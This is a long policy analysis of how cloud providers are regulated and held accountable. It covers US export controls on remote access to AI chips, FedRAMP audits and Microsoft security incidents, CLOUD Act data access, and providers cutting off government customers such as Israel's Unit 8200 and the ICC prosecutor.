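A provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several of its own sites if they count as "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A hyperscaler's data centres in the same region might easily meet that description. Unrelated companies' data centres probably would not, so a Chinese developer might still rent 750 H100s from each of ten companies, for a total of 7,500. Training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

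It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. Wiley describe computing power supplied to "an entity", Morrison Foerster refer to "companies", and the rule's text uses both. A cautious provider would count all customers from embargoed countries together, because under that reading ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would exceed the threshold.

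### Why providers have to check their customers

The rule does not create a general KYC duty. It does not require providers to collect identity documents from every customer, certify a compliance programme every year or report each training run. For example, a provider can rent 5,000 H100s to a German car maker without telling the Commerce Department.

But the provider has to know that the car maker is German, and a company registered in Frankfurt might have a parent in Shanghai. The bureau expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. The exporter may need a licence before it can ship anything, so it will probably demand written assurances from the data centre, which will demand them from its customers. Breaking export law can bring a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and a shipment of several thousand AI chips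 can be worth more than $100m.

This mostly covers the identity checks in Egan and Heim's proposal but leaves out its reporting of suspicious customers. The provider's work is easier because it does not have to judge whether a model is dangerous, but harder because ownership can be difficult to trace through several companies in different countries.

In one case, the provider also has to know what the chips are doing. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, do not need a licence. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s for this purpose and use half of them to train a language model. The telemetry experiments do not show that a provider could detect this, because developers train recommender systems too. The provider would probably rely on the retailer's declaration, perhaps with a right to inspect its code.

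### Arguments over the rule

The argument for the rule is that the government already requires a licence before a Chinese company can own these chips abroad, so it makes little sense to let the same company rent thousands of them without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI in general. The rule also gives the government considerable influence over foreign data centres, which depend on American chip designs even when their operators have no office in the United States.

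Critics question how well the government prepared the rule. The bureau issued it as an "interim final" rule, so it took effect before the public could comment, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. The press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a bureau rule written by someone else. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing Brazil and the four Asian countries. It also asks whether more licences would achieve more than better enforcement of the existing ones.

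That second question matters because checks on tenants do nothing about chips that smugglers have already taken into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of the difference could arise because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records their next stop. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the report infers from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 on the routes through Indonesia and Malaysia that many are AI servers. The trade data are good evidence of indirect trade in expensive servers, but weaker evidence for the estimated total.

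The new licences for those two countries might reduce this trade, but Heim and Egan's earlier objection to a ban still applies to the rental business. Case-by-case licences could in theory keep some Chinese customers on American chips, though how many would depend largely on how many licences the bureau grants.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". The firm advises companies affected by the rule, but its concern is reasonable because the bureau had told data centres for years that providing computing power was not an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows that position without fully reversing it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, overstates the change when it says the rule treats remote access as an export. The licence is still for the chips,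 though the supplier needs it because of the remote customer.

The effects reported so far are mainly on suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also report that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58bn in delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. These reports date from the first two weeks, when suppliers may have been stopping everything while their lawyers reviewed the rule.

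The effect on Chinese developers is still mostly a forecast. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks they may train their models in China and run them abroad. But the rule is meant to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so a developer serving users from a data centre in Malaysia would need to stay below the threshold or get a licence. Existing tenants may keep their access until February, and a loss of computing power can take months to affect a developer's models.

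### Congress, Europe and China

Since the rule depends on exports, it leaves a gap for chips that stay in the United States. A company that buys chips from an American seller for its data centre in Texas has not exported them, even if all its customers are in Beijing. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

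The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access by foreigners. The department could then regulate chip rentals even when no chip crosses a border. Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among coming legislation in December. The Cloud Security Act would be much milder because reporting under it would be voluntary. Providers might welcome legal permission to report suspicious customers but would have little commercial reason to look for them.

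The EU, the UK and China do not appear to have an equivalent rule for companies that rent out AI chips. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop AI models and systems or put their names on them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. A cloud provider has these duties only if it offers a model of its own. The Act also requires suppliers of services used in a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and help they will give. This requirement might sometimes apply to a cloud provider, but it would not oblige the provider to investigate its customers.

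In Britain, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require large cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, whether or not AI is involved. China's Cybersecurity Law sets broad real-name rules for internet services, so providers there identify many of their customers. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. Alibaba, for example, would be responsible for a chatbot it offers to the public, but the measures do not require it to report how much computing power another company used for training.

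### Domestic and government customers

American presidents have mostly based these rules on their foreign-affairs powers, which helps explain why the rules seldom cover American customers. Trump's 2021 order relied on a law for emergencies originating abroad, and the current rule relies on export law. Biden used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to obtain reports from American developers.

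The table shows how the customer checks would apply if a public body rented enough computing power. The entries for the 2024 proposal and SB 1047 are interpretations of broad wording that no court has tested.

| Measure | US public body | Foreign public body |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule | Not covered | Probably covered, like any other foreign customer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably covered for a Californian agency; doubtful for a federal one | Probably covered |
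| November 2026 rule | Not covered | Probably covered if it is from an embargoed country or Macau |

None of these measures lets anyone check whether a democratic government is using AI lawfully. If an American police department rented 10,000 H100s to analyse people's messages, the November rule would not require its provider to ask anything about it.

The rule can still affect government customers. If a Malaysian ministry rents from a local data centre that also has a large Chinese tenant, the data centre may have trouble getting new chips for either of them. The exemption for American companies may have a bigger effect. Suppose Brazil's tax authority wants to train a model on advanced chips. The supplier needs a US licence if the authority orders them for its own data centre, but only has to report the shipment if AWS orders the same chips for a data centre in São Paulo. The tax authority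 would probably get access to the chips sooner by renting them from AWS, but it would then depend on an American provider to keep the model running.

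## What audits and breach investigations found inside government clouds

A government that rents computers from AWS or Microsoft needs a way to check how the company protects the government's data. Most US agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has vetted commercial cloud services since 2011. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. Agencies used to vet each service separately, but under FedRAMP they can all use one agency's review.

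### How FedRAMP reviews a service

The provider first writes a system security plan, which explains how its service meets requirements called controls. These cover, for example, who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how quickly the provider fixes known flaws. A service in the High category, for unclassified data whose loss could have "severe or catastrophic" effects, must meet about 400 controls.

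An outside firm, called a third-party assessment organisation, then tests the service and writes a report. An official at an agency that wants the service reads the documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP's staff review the package last. If they approve it, the service appears as authorised on a public marketplace. Unfixed problems go on a list of repairs with deadlines. After authorisation, the provider reports the results of its vulnerability scans every month, and the outside firm returns every year.

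The provider chooses and pays the outside audit firm. A former GSA official told the American news organisation ProPublica in 2025 that this was like a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. The GSA sees no inherent conflict of interest as long as the auditors meet professional standards.

In March 2025 FedRAMP began introducing a faster route called 20x. Providers using it show that they meet a shorter set of security indicators, with automated checks where possible, and do not need an agency sponsor. That August, FedRAMP gave priority to AI chat services that federal staff would use routinely. FedRAMP's marketplace now separates 20x services from those reviewed under the older Rev5 rules, and puts each service in a class from A to D according to how much documentation and reporting the class requires.

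Automated checks can confirm that a provider has, for example, switched on encryption, and can do so far more often than a yearly visit. They are less useful for discovering something the provider never described. FedRAMP also has fewer people to look for such omissions. In March 2026 ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10m, its lowest in a decade, while issuing a record number of authorisations.

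### Five years on GCC High

The same ProPublica investigation describes FedRAMP's review of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The investigation draws on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department reviewed GCC High itself and began using it in early 2020. The package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted and decrypted as it moved between Microsoft's servers, because anyone who controls a server where data is decrypted may be able to read it. Microsoft said that drawing these for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption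 strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted.

The talks continued in this way until October 2023. By then the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the package and held 18 detailed technical sessions with Microsoft. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told the company it would have to start again if it still wanted an authorisation.

John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, so there was "always something missing". Former reviewers replied that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. Two people who helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which are built on decades-old code. If so, FedRAMP may have been asking for something Microsoft did not have.

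Two outside assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, apparently had similar trouble. According to a former reviewer, they privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, which suggests that it did not expect them to put everything in reports their clients would read.

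The Justice Department sided with Microsoft. Its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, criticised FedRAMP's work at a meeting in December 2023, according to two people who were there. Rogers had approved GCC High for the department and would have been accountable if somebody hacked it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and her decisions on GCC High.

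In 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and examined other evidence. The team got through only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities in those two, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". The second team reached much the same conclusion without relying on the diagrams, which is a fairly good answer to Bergin's complaint.

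FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning that the product carried unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had allowed agencies to adopt it during the review, and each new user made refusal harder. Leaving would also have been costly for those agencies, as it is for most cloud customers.

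In April 2024, six months after Conrad had ended the review, Microsoft's Richard Wakeman (2024) wrote in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* that GCC High had "completed multiple FedRAMP High impact level audits". An assessor's audit is only one stage of the FedRAMP process, but a defence contractor reading that sentence might have thought that the government had approved the product.

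Microsoft rejects ProPublica's account in *Built on Trust*, a reply by Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365 engineering. Lorimer calls the reporting "flawed" and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He says that long exchanges are normal for a large system, that authorisations usually come with a list of repairs, and that agencies can read the whole security package. This may all be true, but Lorimer does not mention the team's lack of confidence or explain how a review of two services could be exhaustive. Agencies often lack the staff to study such a package, which was one of the reasons for creating FedRAMP.

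The government has since changed how it describes FedRAMP's purpose. A 2024 White House memorandum described an expert body that could test providers' claims. The GSA now says FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide. GCC High would have failed that test too, in the judgement of FedRAMP's own reviewers.

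### The email intrusion of 2023

Conrad ended the first review a few months after a serious breach of another Microsoft government service, which FedRAMP had already authorised. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public investigation of a breach at a hyperscaler. The Board included federal officials and private experts, and Microsoft cooperated with it.

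When a person logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a pass that the mail servers accept in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key so the servers can recognise it as genuine. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, created by Microsoft in 2016, and used it to sign their own tokens. The key should have worked only for personal accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the servers accept it for organisations' accounts as well. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. They entered the accounts of 22 organisations and 503 related individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

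Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after a large outage linked to the process. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still in use.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw something odd on 15 June, and the next day they got several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. It compared this activity with the usual pattern and raised an alert when an unfamiliar application appeared. The rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

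The State Department had the log only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included extra logging. The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had done the same. Even among organisations that had this very large log, few analysed it in detail, and a small agency would struggle to do so.

The Commerce Department did not have the licence for the better logging. Microsoft told it about the breach on 23 June and at first dated the theft of its data to 21 June, but logs Microsoft later provided showed that the hackers had got in by 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce after the attack but could not supply the earlier records, because it had never collected them for a customer without the licence. It had other internal logs but shared only parts of them. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre could not check what Microsoft said about earlier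 activity, because the British victims also lacked the extra logs. The centre spent the first two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's initial advice had pointed to the wrong method of attack.

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and its contracts and the law limited what it could tell the US government about them. Some people who received its warnings mistook them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had accessed his account.

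When the Board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had investigated 46 possible explanations, and in September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the key had leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such file. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, and until then customers believed that the company knew how the theft had happened.

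The most direct result of the case was better logging. According to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Microsoft began giving federal civilian agencies the expanded logs in early 2024, regardless of their licence, and doubled the default retention period from 90 days to 180. These changes would have helped the Commerce Department, but they would not have explained how the hackers got the signing key, which Microsoft suspects they took in 2021. The Board wanted providers to keep records of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires.

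The Board also found that federal security rules did not consistently require providers to handle keys and tokens securely. A provider could therefore pass its audits and still have the weakness that the hackers later used. The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine older authorisations and hold special reviews of important services.

No similar board is available to investigate the next breach. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). They were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks at the time. Lawfare later reported that the administration had kept the executive order that created the Board but had not replaced its members.

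### Engineers in China

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for almost ten years to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To work within this rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who carried out the foreign engineers' instructions.

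When an engineer in China took on a repair to the Pentagon's system, the engineer met an escort by video call and sent commands for the escort to paste in. Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the escort job at $18 an hour and required a clearance but not technical skills. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said an escort would have "no idea" if a file with an innocent name did something malicious. He also thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

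Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data, and that an internal process checked requests for anything unsafe. A former Microsoft vice-president said that audit logs could reveal a problem. ProPublica found a weakness that a spy could have used, and Chinese law makes it hard for an engineer in China to refuse a request from the security services. ProPublica did not find that any of the engineers had misused the arrangement.

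Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts to the government. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted to the Pentagon's IT agency in February 2025, which the agency accepted. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan states that screened operators escort "non-screened personnel". It does not mention that some of those people are foreigners working in China, or that an escort may come from a staffing company.

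John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, blamed "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". Any audit built on the provider's own description has this weakness, because an official could confirm that every sentence in the plan was accurate and still not learn where the engineers were. The Justice Department had a similar experience with GCC High, which it chose partly because only US citizens were supposed to maintain its systems. A Justice employee told ProPublica that officials there learned about the Chinese engineers from the news reports. Microsoft says it told Justice officials before 2020, though not in the written plan.

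Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July, soon after the story became public. In August, ProPublica reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code, and a new outside audit. According to ProPublica's summary, new rules in September barred the use of staff from adversarial countries, required escorts to understand the technology they supervised, and required providers to log the commands escorts ran for foreign engineers, with the names and countries of the people involved.

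Congress put the ban into law in December. The law covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, applies even when an American supervises them, and requires the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). The list does not include other countries with engineers, such as India. The Pentagon had said in August that escorted foreign staff might still be an "acceptable risk", depending on where they came from.

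### Why the known cases involve Microsoft

All three cases concern Microsoft, but that does not show that other providers are safer. Microsoft sells email and office software to most of the US government, so it attracts more hackers and journalists. When ProPublica asked whether other providers used digital escorts, AWS and Google declined to comment on the record and Oracle did not respond. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), ordered by Congress and begun in March, may give a better answer because it is not limited to Microsoft.

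The Cyber Safety Review Board asked all the major American cloud providers how they protect their identity systems, and found that others had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token would not match any entry. This is good evidence that Microsoft was behind in that area in 2023, but weak evidence about other kinds of security.

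The three cases also cannot show how often such failures happen, only that serious ones can pass through the system. The email intrusion came to light because one customer had bought a log and written a rule for it, and the other two because people talked to reporters. None came to light through a routine FedRAMP audit. Nobody knows how many similar problems had no such customer or source to reveal them.

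### American warrants for data in Europe

European governments worry about American companies and courts much as others worry that a Chinese engineer might have to obey the Chinese state. They usually cite the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute that began in 2013, when US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal because the law at the time did not clearly cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

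Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Storing a ministry's files in a Paris data centre therefore doesn't exempt them if the company that runs it is subject to American jurisdiction. A European company that does enough business in the United States can come under the Act too.

Under the Act, American investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to get the content of stored emails or documents, including foreign ones. They must present evidence of a crime and describe what they are looking for. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. The Act creates a specific procedure for this only where that country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on the court's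 general willingness to consider foreign law. A court can also temporarily forbid the provider to tell the customer about the order. Demands for foreign intelligence come under separate laws and are usually secret.

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft examined each request and resisted those without a proper legal basis.

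The first part of that answer got most of the attention, but it only confirmed what the Act already required. The second part would be more informative if anyone could check it. A French ministry has no log of what Microsoft's lawyers send to an American court, and an order might forbid Microsoft from telling the ministry. The risk for an ordinary public body may well be small, since American prosecutors have little reason to want a French town's housing records. It would be greater for a ministry involved in a trade dispute or a sanctions case.

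### Who holds the keys

A government can reduce this risk by encrypting its data and controlling the key, but how much this helps depends on where the key is kept. In the simplest arrangement, the provider manages the keys and can decrypt the data if a court orders it to. Many providers also let customers manage their own keys in the provider's key service. The customer then decides who may use a key and can see when somebody does, but the provider still runs the service.

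The strongest option is to keep the key outside the provider's cloud, on equipment the customer controls. The provider then needs that equipment to unlock the data each time. If the customer refuses, a provider that receives a warrant can hand over only encrypted files. The CLOUD Act does not itself require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. The provider could still have to disclose the customer's billing records.

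This works well for backups and archives but much less well for AI. A model cannot summarise a case file it cannot read, so the customer has to unlock the file, and the provider's computers then hold it in readable form. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepted encryption with keys held in Europe as a safeguard for stored data. But it knew of no effective technical safeguard where a cloud provider needed to process the data unencrypted.

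Confidential computing narrows that gap for AI services that use it, since an agency could release its key only to a chip running the software it expected. The agency would then also have to trust the chip's maker, which is usually American as well.

### What a security audit leaves out about AI

FedRAMP's controls are meant to keep data confidential, accurate and available. If the benefits agency sent its claimants' files to a model hosted on an authorised service, an assessor would check whether the service encrypts the files and which employees can access them. The assessment would not cover whether the model wrongly accuses disabled claimants of fraud more often than others, or whether the agency had the legal right to use the files. A service could therefore meet all 400 or so controls while the agency used it unlawfully.

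Newer American rules for military AI mostly have the same focus. The defence act of December 2025 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It also sets deadlines for officials who authorise cloud services. A deadline might have forced an earlier decision on GCC High, but because so many agencies depended on the product, it could also have led officials to approve it with even less evidence.

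A separate White House memorandum of April 2025 told agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, assess their effects and keep monitoring them. But each agency does this work on its own systems, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. To check an agency's account, an outside auditor would have to compare it with other records, such as the provider's bills and the log of prompts.

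A benefits agency that starts logging its prompts only after the first complaint will not be able to recover earlier prompts, just as the Commerce Department could not recover activity that nobody had recorded for it.

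## Cases of cloud service cut off or threatened

Proposals to make cloud providers enforce AI rules assume that a provider would act against a customer who broke them. This assumption is hard to test with government customers, because most disputes stay private. In 2025, three organisations publicly lost some of their Microsoft services: Israel's Ministry of Defence, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague and Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service against the ministry, while the other two cases followed from sanctions.

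### How Microsoft learned about Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, similar in remit to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 and won his support for a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store there.

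The unit turned to Azure because its own servers could not hold an entire population's calls, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The archive took up as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to a later Guardian story that the Irish Examiner republished as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Leaked Microsoft documents showed that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in total on the company's Dutch servers, but it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

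Microsoft had already investigated its work for the ministry once, and announced the results in May 2025 (Microsoft 2025). An internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees, found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry ran on other providers' clouds. The phone calls were on Microsoft's own cloud, where the review also found nothing wrong.

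The Guardian's report gave Microsoft a particular unit, type of data and country to look for. On 15 August the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. According to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and nobody opened the ministry's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

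On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to the ministry, along with particular storage and AI services. An Azure subscription is a unit of billing and administration, and a large customer can have hundreds. Microsoft could therefore avoid closing the ministry's whole account, but it still could not single out a workload by its contents.

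Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft's bills would have shown heavy storage use in one country, but that storage could equally have held satellite images or ordinary backups. A compute threshold would not have helped either, because storing recordings takes hardly any computation. In this case, Microsoft could confirm an allegation from its business records, but only after someone else had made it.

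Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's headquarters did. The Guardian reported that Microsoft and Unit 8200 had worked together on the plan to move intelligence material into Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a Microsoft team travelled to Israel in spring 2026 to investigate a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of Microsoft Israel left, as did several managers in its governance department. If the claim is correct, the first review may have failed partly because employees withheld information, not only because Microsoft would not read customer data.

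### The data left before the cut-off

Microsoft took 50 days from the Guardian's report to disable the services. Unit 8200 seems to have needed much less time to react, since the Guardian's sources said it moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication. Copying 8,000 terabytes in ten days would take a connection of about 74 gigabits per second:

8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 864,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 × 10^10 bits per second

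A provider that meters traffic could notice a transfer of that size, but customers are normally free to take their data elsewhere. Banks have a similar problem with customers they suspect, and American law forbids them to tell a customer that they have filed a report. Microsoft could not investigate in secret because it learned of the allegation from a newspaper.

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to AWS. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment. Israeli officials said the unit had anticipated the cut-off and backed up its data. One told the Associated Press (AP) the military had suffered "no damage to the operational capabilities". Microsoft would not tell AP how it would stop the military from shifting the surveillance to its other Azure subscriptions, according to AP's report in SecurityWeek.

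A criminal case in the United States suggests the backups may have been incomplete. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi of taking part in the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and their evidence includes six recordings of phone calls from that day. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the original files since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked access. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* reported this in October 2026.

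The FBI still has its copies, and the lost access does not mean that Microsoft deleted the originals. The official who saw no damage was talking about military operations, so both accounts could be true. But if the Shin Bet is right, disabling the services affected more than the surveillance programme, because it also made evidence for a criminal trial harder to authenticate. Microsoft might have had no objection to storing that evidence.

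Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change the factual findings. Microsoft had given the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. The company plans stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and regular checks on how its policies apply when circumstances change. It is also giving employees more guidance and has opened a channel for them to report concerns anonymously.

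None of these measures gives Microsoft a new way to inspect what a customer stores. It will still depend largely on employees, journalists or others to report misuse, although the anonymous channel might bring a warning sooner. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter in which rights groups made a broader request, that Microsoft review all its contracts with the Israeli military and other Israeli authorities.

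### Project Nimbus and a promise not to interfere

According to estimates cited by Globes, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft to supply mainly desktop software. The defence ministry was due to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of the year, probably on a smaller scale.

Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, in 2021. It is worth $1.2bn and runs for an initial seven years. The companies agreed to build data centres in Israel so that government data would be less exposed to foreign regulation.

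A term in the Nimbus contract would reportedly rule out a cut-off like Microsoft's. In October 2025, the three outlets that had exposed the Azure archive described leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a final version of the contract. According to the +972 article, as republished by The Wire, the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaches the companies' terms of service.

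Another contract term would require Google and Amazon to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court demanded Israel's data under a gag order, according to Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*. They would do this by paying Israel an amount that indicated which country had asked for the data, as Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* explains. Doing this to get around an American gag order would probably break American law.

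Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. Google has also said that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" (KQED). That statement does not rule out military use. The Intercept (2024) found that the Ministry of Defence and the military are both Nimbus customers, and that an Israeli procurement document requires two state-owned weapons makers to use Amazon and Google for cloud computing.

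The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus in late 2024. By April 2026, Amazon had not replied, and Google had promised answers but given no meaningful ones, according to EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026).

The evidence on Nimbus is weaker than the evidence on Azure, where Microsoft itself confirmed the main facts. The Nimbus evidence comes from leaked documents and unnamed sources, and no public dispute has tested how the contract term works. A contract with Israel could not exempt an American company from US sanctions, but it could make a voluntary cut-off very costly.

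If the reports are accurate, Microsoft's enforcement helped push the military towards two providers that had promised not to enforce their own terms. Other governments could demand the same promise, and a large customer would have a good chance of getting it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about similar restrictions set by a model developer.

### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor. A few months earlier, the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to Khan, with criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1m fine.

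Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address, court staff told AP, and he moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Quell (2025) reported this in May in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*. Khan's British bank had also blocked his accounts.

On 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Smith repeated the second point in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements are compatible with AP's report, because the court could keep its service while one person lost an account.

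The British government seems to have taken these statements as a full denial. A member of the House of Lords asked what the loss of Khan's account implied for the government's use of Microsoft products. Ministers answered in July that Microsoft had "strongly denied this action" and that it would be inappropriate to comment further, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft had publicly acknowledged the disconnection more than a month earlier.

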